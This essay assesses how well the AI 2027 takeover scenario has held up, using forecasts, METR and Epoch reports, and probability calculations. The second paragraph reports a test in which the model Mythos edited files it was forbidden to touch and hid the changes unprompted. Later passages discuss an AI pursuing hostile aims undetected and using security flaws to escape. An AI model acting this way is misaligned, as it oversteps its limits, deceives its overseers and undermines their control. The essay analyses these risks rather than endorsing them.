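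Marcus's doubts about reliability have held up better. Brendan Halstead, one of the AI 2027 team's forecasters, thinks that AI's poor judgement and misalignment have already limited how much it helps programmers, and could become the main obstacle to automating coding. Marcus's complaint about synthetic data also remains largely unanswered. METR's estimate covers "well-specified tasks", whose answers are the easiest to check. AI could be improving quickly at these without getting better at predicting the course of a war, the sort of problem Marcus had in mind.

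The row on drives is the hardest to fill in. In 2025 Marcus wrote that no language model had developed drives in any deep sense. FutureSearch describes a test in which Mythos found a way to edit files it was not supposed to touch, then hid the changes without being told to. Anthropic classed such behaviour as reckless. An AI with its own aims might hide a change, but so might one that had merely learned in training that visible rule-breaking lowers its score. The race ending requires an AI that pursues a hostile aim for months while its developers look for signs of it, which is much more than this test showed.

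### Did the steps slip and recover together?

If fast AI progress is a common cause of the technical steps, they should tend to fall behind and catch up together. They have done so to a fair extent. In February 2026, test scores, the speed-up of research and company valuations were all behind the scenario's schedule. By spring, according to Lifland's comments on Second Thoughts, valuations were about on trend and revenue was further ahead than before. The length of coding tasks that AI could manage was also growing faster, and by November the research speed-up, which had scored worst, seemed to be ahead of schedule.

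Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives a more careful test. It fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The report attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, so the three accelerations have a common cause.

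The political and social steps did not happen. China had not nationalised its AI research by August, and public concern in the poll had barely changed. So the evidence supports treating the technical steps, but not the whole scenario, as one connected group.

The record also counts against Marcus's claim that one late step delays the entire timeline. The great research agents were late, but a year later the research speed-up they produce was five months early, by the AI 2027 team's estimate.

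How much passing one step should change the forecast for the rest depends on how the steps are connected. If they are independent, with Marcus's 5% chance each, passing the first leaves the joint probability of the other seven unchanged at about 8 in 10 billion. If they instead share the strong common cause described in the reply to Marcus, passing one raises the probability of the favourable world, where each step has a 90% chance, from 5% to 90%. The joint probability of the other seven is then about 43%.

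Neither calculation fits AI 2027. The first leaves out the evident connections between the technical steps, and the second is valid only if whatever makes AI research easy to automate also makes AIs hostile and governments careless.

### What the early steps can't tell us

To see how far technical success alone can move a forecast, suppose the three imaginary readers of AI 2027 all became certain that AI capable of defeating humanity would exist by the end of 2027, but kept their probabilities for the three later conditions.

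| Core chain on the story's dates | Doubtful reader | Undecided reader | Worried reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| In April 2025 | 0.003% | 0.4% | 9% |
| If the capability were certain | 0.6% | 8% | 45% |

The doubtful reader's figure rises 200-fold but stays below 1%, and the doubtful and worried readers would still differ by a factor of about 75. The evidence up to December 2026 also falls far short of certainty, because a superhuman AI researcher does not yet exist. AI that could defeat humanity would have to be far more capable than that.

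Most of the early successes should change a forecast less than they seem to. A commenter on Second Thoughts complained that AI 2027 combines two stories, fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and then a sudden leap, and that the first doesn't imply the second. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance to the view that AI will soon improve itself explosively. If the events of 2025 had an 80% chance under that view and a 60% chance under a slower one, their happening raises the 30% only to 36%. METR's estimate is better evidence because the two views differ more on how likely such a speed-up was. If its chance was 15% under the explosive view and 3% under the slower one, accepting the estimate would raise the 36% to about 74%.

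We can learn little from either piece of evidence about what a superhuman AI would want. Lifland and colleagues wrote that companies were not on track to align one, but they were judging methods that nobody has yet tried on such a system. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold for automated research in July, but agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models at that time was low. An AI can be very useful for research without being able or inclined to take over.

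Government decisions are just as hard to infer from technical progress. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government may press an AI company to loosen its limits. One federal judge blocked the supply-chain label, while an appeals court upheld a parallel one in September 2026, as The Next Web reported. The committee in AI 2027 instead has to decide whether to keep using a system that its own researchers suspect of working against them, a choice no government is known to have faced. The forecasts for 2027 deliberately leave such choices out. If a superhuman researcher would have a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and the chance of a slowdown that prevents it is 20%, the overall chance is 56%. The authors wrote their November update partly to make that slowdown more likely, by calling for an industry-wide pause.

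The nearest thing to evidence about the takeover itself is AI's growing ability to hack, which could make a takeover easier or harder. An AI that finds thousands of security flaws could use them to escape or to attack. But Anthropic gave Mythos to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft so that they could find and fix the flaws first, which is the kind of defence Buterin expected.
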